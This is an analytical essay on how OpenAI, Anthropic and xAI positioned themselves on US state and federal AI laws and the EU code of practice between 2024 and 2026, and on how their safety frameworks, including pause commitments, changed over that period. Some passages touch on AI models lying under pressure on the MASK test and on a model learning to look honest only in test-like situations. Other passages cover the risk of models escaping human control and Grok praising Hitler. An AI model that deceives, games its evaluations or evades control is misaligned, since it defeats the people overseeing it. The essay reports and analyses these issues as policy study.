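Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, he objected mainly to using a model's cost and computation to decide whether to regulate it (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

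The first objection has some merit. The state agency could have lowered the computation threshold, but the $100 million condition would still have excluded models that cost less to train. However, this objection supports a broader law, which Newsom did not propose. The second objection does not apply well to this bill, because a model that can help design a pathogen can do so whether its owner sells it for use in hospitals or for help with homework.

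He did not accept OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, provided it was based on evidence. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public.

### Could a stronger bill have passed?

Safety advocates accused Anthropic of weakening the bill. Amodei answered them in a long post in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) published a translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*. He wrote that the original bill never had any chance of becoming law. He said every large AI company, a group that did not yet include Anthropic, detested it, and he believed a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them became neutral.

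Amodei therefore looked for a compromise. By his account, he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted alternative structures for it, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition and nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Amodei also says he called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's support. He is an interested party recalling private conversations, and his account is warmer about the bill than his 2025 comment to KQED that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" about it.

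The advocates are right that the amended text made a real concession by dropping penalties before harm occurs, though new publication duties partly offset it. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported that the amendments followed Anthropic's advice and left the state with less power over AI laboratories. Wiener said he had addressed concerns raised by "Anthropic and many others in the industry".

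Amodei is probably right that the original bill had little chance of becoming law. Newsom vetoed the weaker version, so he would hardly have signed the stronger one. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" after the amendments. The legislature would also have struggled to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, recorded 49 in favour.

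The compromise failed too, so it was not necessarily the best course. Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered too few models, and Anthropic's requests did not address it. Anthropic's July letter had asked for an agency with the power to raise the threshold, which could have reduced the number of models covered. If Newsom meant what he wrote, the amendments addressed the wrong problem. Amodei's account implies that Newsom's real concern was industry opposition, in which case the amendments were relevant but did not go far enough to win over the other companies.

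Musk's endorsement complicates Amodei's theory about neutrality. If xAI counted as a large AI company in 2024, the bill met Amodei's condition and still failed, so one company's consent may have been necessary but was not enough. Better evidence for his view came in 2025, when a narrower bill, SB 53, became law. Amodei says Wiener had to make concessions on that bill until a large company besides Anthropic was at least neutral.

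## 2025: state laws, federal preemption and the European code

By the time SB 53 became law in September 2025, the companies were arguing mainly over who should regulate them. Donald Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January and ordered an AI Action Plan to protect American dominance of the field. In February the White House asked the public what the plan should contain, and the federal research office NITRD later published 10,068 replies.

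### What the companies asked of the White House

OpenAI's submission, signed by its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for relief from state law. Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that they would help China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership with the Department of Commerce, in which the government would test participating companies' models. In return, the companies would get classified information about threats, an easier path to federal contracts, and exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

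In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), Lehane described this as an exchange of testing for protection from liability. The government would have gained little from it, since OpenAI had already agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to its models. Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025) made the same point. OpenAI still wanted Congress to legislate, but to remove duties rather than impose them, so Meyer's conclusion that it no longer wanted federal legislation is not quite right. A footnote in OpenAI's submission concedes that only an act of Congress can override state laws.

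Anthropic (2025) focused on the government's own ability to test models. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and to have NIST develop tests for national security risks. It wrote that developers should have to run such tests "if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks". *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a study of the replies, found that advocacy for safety was largely absent from the industry's submissions, with Anthropic a notable exception. But Anthropic was asking for less than in 2023, when Amodei proposed compulsory tests to the Senate without this condition.

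Anthropic didn't specify how much evidence would be enough, but by its own account some already existed. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The submission doesn't mention state laws.

OpenAI had recently published a similar warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Mowshowitz, in *More on Various AI Action Plans* (2025), quotes a critic who could not reconcile this warning with OpenAI's modest proposals. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee replied that the company's submission does mention biological weapons, and that the company had to work out what the White House would listen to. The submission mentions them only in a list of risks on which the government would share intelligence and tools, and nothing it proposed would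 have applied to a company that ignored the danger.

Neither company asked for American development to slow down. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026, and wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of power for the industry by 2027. It projected that the cluster needed to train a single frontier model would by then use a tenth of that power.

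Anthropic did want to slow AI development in China. It asked the government to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and to reduce the number of chips that could be exported without review to countries where smuggling was a risk. OpenAI also wanted to keep chips from China, but would have let many more countries import American chips without a cap. This would have widened the market for American AI, including OpenAI's.

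xAI seems to have filed nothing. Meyer's comparison of the main submissions omits it. Carvão and colleagues, who sorted all the replies with a language model and read 45 of them closely, do not include it among the 16 large technology companies they identified. This is not proof, since a filing could have gone in under another name. Musk also had less need to write in, because he was then working for Trump as a senior adviser. Any advice he gave in person would have left no public record.

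### The ten-year moratorium

On 8 May Altman told a Senate committee that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulations". According to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, he wanted a single federal framework with a "light touch". House Republicans soon proposed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", with similar wording for AI systems and automated decisions. The bill did not include a federal framework to replace the state rules.

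Mowshowitz, who quoted the clause in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, expected it to violate the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike matters unrelated to the budget from this kind of bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, got around the rule by tying the ban to federal broadband money, which states would risk losing if they enforced AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said $42 billion was at stake in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Cruz's side maintained that only a new $500 million fund was affected.

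Amodei attacked the moratorium in *The New York Times* on 5 June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard that would require developers to publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks, and to disclose what they had done to make a model safe before release. This was again milder than his 2023 proposal, because a company could still have released a model after disclosing a bad test result.

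Amodei also accepted preemption. Under his plan, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which a national standard might later supersede. He and Altman ultimately wanted much the same thing, a single federal standard, but disagreed about what should happen until Congress wrote one. If Congress failed to act for five years, the moratorium would leave frontier models without any state or federal rules for that time, while under Amodei's plan California's rules would apply throughout.

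Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* described the article as an attempt to burden Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic stood to gain because it already published most of what he wanted to make compulsory. But writing and publishing a safety policy costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the rule seems unlikely to have kept any competitor out. The charge would be stronger against the licensing requirement Altman proposed in 2023.

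OpenAI did not campaign openly for the moratorium, but Lehane came close to endorsing it in June, when he wrote on LinkedIn that the patchwork of state laws wasn't working and would get worse. The moratorium would have given OpenAI the exemption it had requested in March, without the voluntary testing included in that request. Musk spent June denouncing the budget bill over its cost, apparently without mentioning the AI clause, and xAI took no known position.

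Cruz nearly saved the measure through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Their version would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

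The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal collapsed. The Republicans who had held out were worried mainly about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), so the vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier models. Amodei's article gave opponents something to quote, and it appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the measure, and they probably mattered more to Republican senators than the head of an AI company did.

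### From the Action Plan to the December order

The administration kept trying to curb state AI laws. Its Action Plan, published on 23 July, proposed considering a state's "AI climate" in federal funding decisions, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the sections on infrastructure and safety testing and repeated its requests for strict export controls and a transparency standard. At a hearing in September, Cruz and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, discussed the threat they saw in California's and Colorado's laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. Late in the year, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up.

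Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which became the main subject of the federal debate in 2026.

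An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A court has to strike the law down, or Congress has to override it. So companies still had to obey California's rules, but they could now hope the rules would not last.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026. It keeps SB 1047's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but counts later fine-tuning towards it, and drops the $100 million cost condition. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, xAI, which had merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, could not rely on its own sales being small.

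These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must also cover the protection of model weights and the risks of models the company uses only internally. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

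Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic had requested a 15-day deadline for SB 1047. The law also defines an incident more narrowly than that bill did, counting the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury.

SB 53 omits the older bill's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top category. The law's main strength is that it makes a company's own framework enforceable, but this is also its weakness, because a company can limit what is enforceable by promising little.

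Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It still preferred federal rules, but argued that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Congress. It also argued that, without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back their voluntary safety work and disclosure. This is the racing problem on a small scale, and a legal duty is a sensible answer to it. The bill would require few changes from Anthropic, whose practice was already close to its requirements.

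OpenAI wanted California to recognise arrangements it had already made elsewhere. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom on 11 August, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) warned that state rules might slow innovation "without improving safety", and imagined such rules hampering California's aerospace companies during the Space Race.

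OpenAI's proposal makes some sense, because the European code addresses many of the same issues as SB 53 and is stricter in places. But companies send their European safety reports mainly to officials, while SB 53 requires them to inform the public. A federal testing agreement is weaker still, because it is voluntary and its results can stay private. OpenAI had already committed to both, so its proposal would have left it with no new duties in California.

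The legislature gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. The state can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, but it cannot do so for the publication duties, and the European code does not count as a substitute. After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law opened a path toward harmony with federal policy. xAI took no known public position. Musk had endorsed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, so an objection to the rules themselves is a less likely explanation for xAI's silence.

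New York's legislature also passed a bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that month that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies.

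Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order, on the condition that the legislature would bring it close to SB 53. The agreed version dropped the ban and adopted California's revenue test. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers from January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

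OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the New York law while asking for a federal one. xAI again took no known position. Lehane later explained OpenAI's change of approach in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. The company now wanted large states to "mirror each other" until they had effectively created a national standard, and he counted California and New York as successes. Matching laws would reduce the problem of a patchwork of state rules, but the strategy also gives OpenAI a reason to resist any stricter state law. The argument over such laws soon moved into election spending.

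### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The code of practice, published three weeks earlier, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. A company that doesn't sign it must still comply and show that it does some other way. A year after the duties took effect, the European Commission gained the power to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

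The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Developers document how they built a model and what it can do, for regulators and for companies that build products on it.
- **Copyright.** Developers respect technical signals that tell web crawlers to stay away, take steps against output that infringes copyright, and give rights holders somewhere to complain.
- **Safety and security.** Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

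The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside both American laws but be nine times the European threshold. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before release, normally bring in independent evaluators, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also promise not to go ahead with a model if its risks are unacceptable. Each company defines what is acceptable, as in its own safety framework, but under the Act the Commission can now restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, a blocking power that neither American law contains.

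OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three chapters of the European code. This was a change of tone for OpenAI. In March, Lehane had listed state laws modelled on European regulation among China's advantages, and OpenAI had urged Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI companies. By August, he was offering the code as a substitute for Californian law.

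xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". It deserves some credit here, because it accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety duties, while Meta refused to sign at all. But its short statement didn't identify anything harmful in the transparency chapter, and the Act's duties on transparency and copyright apply to xAI regardless. The objection to disclosure was consistent, at least: in December xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

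### Positions at the end of 2025

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission on the AI Action Plan | Voluntary testing in return for exemption from state rules | Government testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | None found |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | Criticised the patchwork, no formal endorsement of the ban | Opposed | No known position |
| SB 53 | Asked that federal or European arrangements count instead | Endorsed | No known position |
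| RAISE Act, final version | Supported | Supported | No known position |
| EU code of practice | Signed all three chapters | Signed all three chapters | Signed safety and security only |

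## The companies' own safety frameworks and how they changed, 2023 to early 2026

The American laws of 2025 rely mainly on the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Twelve companies, including OpenAI and xAI, had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

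### How a framework works

In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a pathogen. It chooses a test, such as comparing how far novices get with and without the model. It then sets a threshold and promises a response if a model crosses it, such as filtering the model's answers, guarding its weights more closely, delaying its release or stopping training.

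Each step can go wrong. Testers can miss an ability that more skilled testers would have drawn out, especially if the company has trained the model to refuse dangerous questions. A threshold can be so vague that nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. The company can also change its promised response, even under SB 53.

At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, jointly promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

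### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic put off defining level 4 but promised to write the tests for it before training a level 3 model.

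Anthropic's central promise was to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, it would protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It would release the model only if experts who spent dozens of hours on each subject failed to extract seriously dangerous help. If a model overshot its level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement about the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

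The policy included a safety margin measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and to repeat them each time effective compute quadrupled. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the tests should give a warning at 10. If a test at 9.9 units finds nothing, the next one comes no later than 39.6, which is below 60. The margin works only if the company can predict how abilities grow with compute.

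Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly heading toward an imminent catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions and would publish its reasons as far as it could.

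### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards but made the tests more flexible. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, and replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. Early signs of self-copying no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

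On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists failures to follow the first version. One round of tests was three days late, some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one subject the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had made its models appreciably more dangerous, which is plausible. It deserves credit for disclosing the failures, but it dealt with two of them partly by relaxing the rules it had broken.

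The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also changed the company's position on competitors. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to write the tests for each level before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the threats it had in mind at this level did not depend much on theft by employees. Later that month it activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its argument may be right,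 but relaxing the standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion.

The activation is nonetheless the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to apply the safeguards at reasonable cost.

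### Version 3 and the end of the one-sided promise

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under its recommendations for the industry, developers would make strong arguments that their models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The list for Anthropic itself consists mostly of security research, monitoring, tests and reports.

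Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to find out also had unclear results. Second, governments had acted slowly, and Washington was more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

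Anthropic's underlying argument was that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the strongest models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. It withdrew the promise just as its tests were becoming hard to pass. Two weeks before version 3 of its framework, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for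 automating AI research.

Anthropic's third reason is good, since a company should not promise something it expects to be impossible. The first does little to justify dropping the promise to pause, because with Claude Opus 4 Anthropic had already treated an unclear result as a reason for caution. The argument about careless rivals is serious, but the 2024 footnote already made an exception for that case. Anthropic could have kept the general promise with that exception, so version 3 gave up more than the argument justified.

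What remains of the promise depends on the competition. Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and made the following commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
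| Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's text does not list the last of these four situations, but it follows from the others and is the most likely. The first two commitments also require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing in private. In the earlier example of two racing companies, Anthropic promised in 2023 to hold back whatever its rival did, but now promises to hold back if the rival does too or is far behind.

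Version 3 is also in tension with the promise made in Seoul. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, it can still go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve such a decision, and the company must publish its reasoning.

The change did give the public more information. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and grades its own progress toward them.

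### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic revised version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times by July 2026. One change let the trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another narrowed who was entitled to see the full risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The July version adds that the company would "strongly consider" a pause even where it had not committed to one, but this states an attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

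Most of the work went into defining when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Anthropic settled on a doubling of the rate of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. The causes must plausibly include automation and seem likely to speed progress up further. If computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined improvement is 9-fold. A doubled rate would therefore bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one.

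On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's website. Five days earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review of the company's August report. METR judged that the danger from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but that it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the unpublished figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic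 on its first policy, but its disagreement with Anthropic's published account suggests that it was independent.

This threshold shows how much the policy had changed. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that a model able to give AI research a massive boost would belong at level 4, and it had promised not to train such a model until the safeguards for that level were ready. In 2026 crossing the threshold required Anthropic to do security research, record and monitor its development work, test its models and publish the findings, but not to stop. It did, however, pause the general release of new advanced models later that month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

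### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause on rivals

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. With safeguards in place, a model had to rate medium or below in every area for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to continue developing it. This was also a commitment to stop development, with no exception for what rivals did.

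The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, covers three main areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two thresholds. A model that reaches "high" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, so testing a model's ability to spread disinformation became voluntary.

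On paper, OpenAI's promise at the highest threshold was firmer than the one Anthropic adopted ten months later. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with critical abilities until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough. But it set that threshold very high. By one measure, self-improvement becomes critical when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's research could therefore speed up a great deal before the company had to halt development.

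The 2025 version also added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. The company must first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have actually changed
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment
- conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
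- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics of OpenAI's clause. Anthropic had given itself a similar exception six months earlier, less prominently and with fewer conditions on how far it could go. OpenAI's conditions are sensible, especially the duty to make the change public, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

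The third condition is also easier to satisfy for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a second unguarded model adds little. Loss of control is different, because each model might go wrong separately. If each carelessly guarded model had a 2% chance of escaping human control in a given year, the chance that at least one of two would escape is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, almost double. A company that applied the clause to loss of control would therefore add to the danger. The same objection applies to Anthropic's argument that its models might add little to a risk others have already created.

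### xAI's framework and its numbers

xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It met the Seoul deadline in form, but it had not set its thresholds. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), a table of tests gives the limit for each as "X%", with an example in brackets, and leaves the real numbers to a future version. For a test of practical laboratory skills in virology the example was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best AI model scored 35.4% at the time. A binding limit of 15% would have been strict, because xAI would have had to make Grok less helpful on these questions than an expert.

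xAI promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May, but published the final version on 20 August, 102 days late. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). Its two main numerical limits require Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

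MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask neutrally what it believes, and count a lie when the two answers conflict. This is a reasonable test of honesty, but a limit of one in two would allow a model that lies in 49% of these cases. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. A model could be honest in conversation and still act against its users when it works alone on a computer. The post also criticized xAI for not disclosing whether Grok met the limit on restricted queries.

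That second limit is weaker than it sounds. If Grok answers 1 restricted query in 20 and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 wordings of a request has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the next, but determined attackers also learn from refusals. This is why Anthropic's 2023 policy had experts attack the whole system for many hours instead of counting refusals on a fixed list.

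xAI does deserve some credit for publishing numbers. Anyone can check a score of 0.49 against a limit of 0.5, while Anthropic's "strong argument" leaves far more to judgement. The difficulty is that xAI's numbers measure the wrong things, or permit too much. By April 2026 it was also training its models against the behaviour it tested for. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company explained that another AI model judges how bad Grok's behaviour is during training and lowers its reward accordingly. This may make Grok more honest, but it could also teach Grok to look honest in situations that resemble the test. xAI uses a modified version of MASK too, which makes its scores hard to compare with anyone else's.

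On 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI renamed the document its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI (2025) sorts behaviour into three groups: vulnerability to abuse, harmful tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and bad uses, such as hacking. The company revised the framework again on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission could start fining companies. That version (xAI, 2026) uses terms from the safety chapter of the European code, the only chapter xAI had signed. The company missed its own deadline in 2025 but updated its framework just before two legal ones, which is modest evidence that the laws made a difference.

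### What the companies released

None of the three frameworks would do much good if a company rushed the tests or kept the results to itself. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly by April 2025. Its new framework relies more on automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews. Automation may have saved some of that time without lowering quality, but automated tests are less likely to uncover a danger that nobody expected.

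The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This was defensible, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time, but it meant that the company decided when it had to publish one. OpenAI was more cautious that July, when it applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, without definite proof that the model had reached the threshold.

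xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card and no published safety tests. A day earlier, the version of Grok that answers users on X had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and a researcher at Anthropic called the launch reckless. Both worked for competitors, but the missing documents were a matter of public record. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It published its first model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, so for those six weeks users had only his word for it.

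This was a worse lapse than OpenAI's, because xAI was promoting Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. If that was true, Grok 4 was the kind of model for which companies had promised to publish their tests. The previous August, Musk had also endorsed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to publish a safety protocol.

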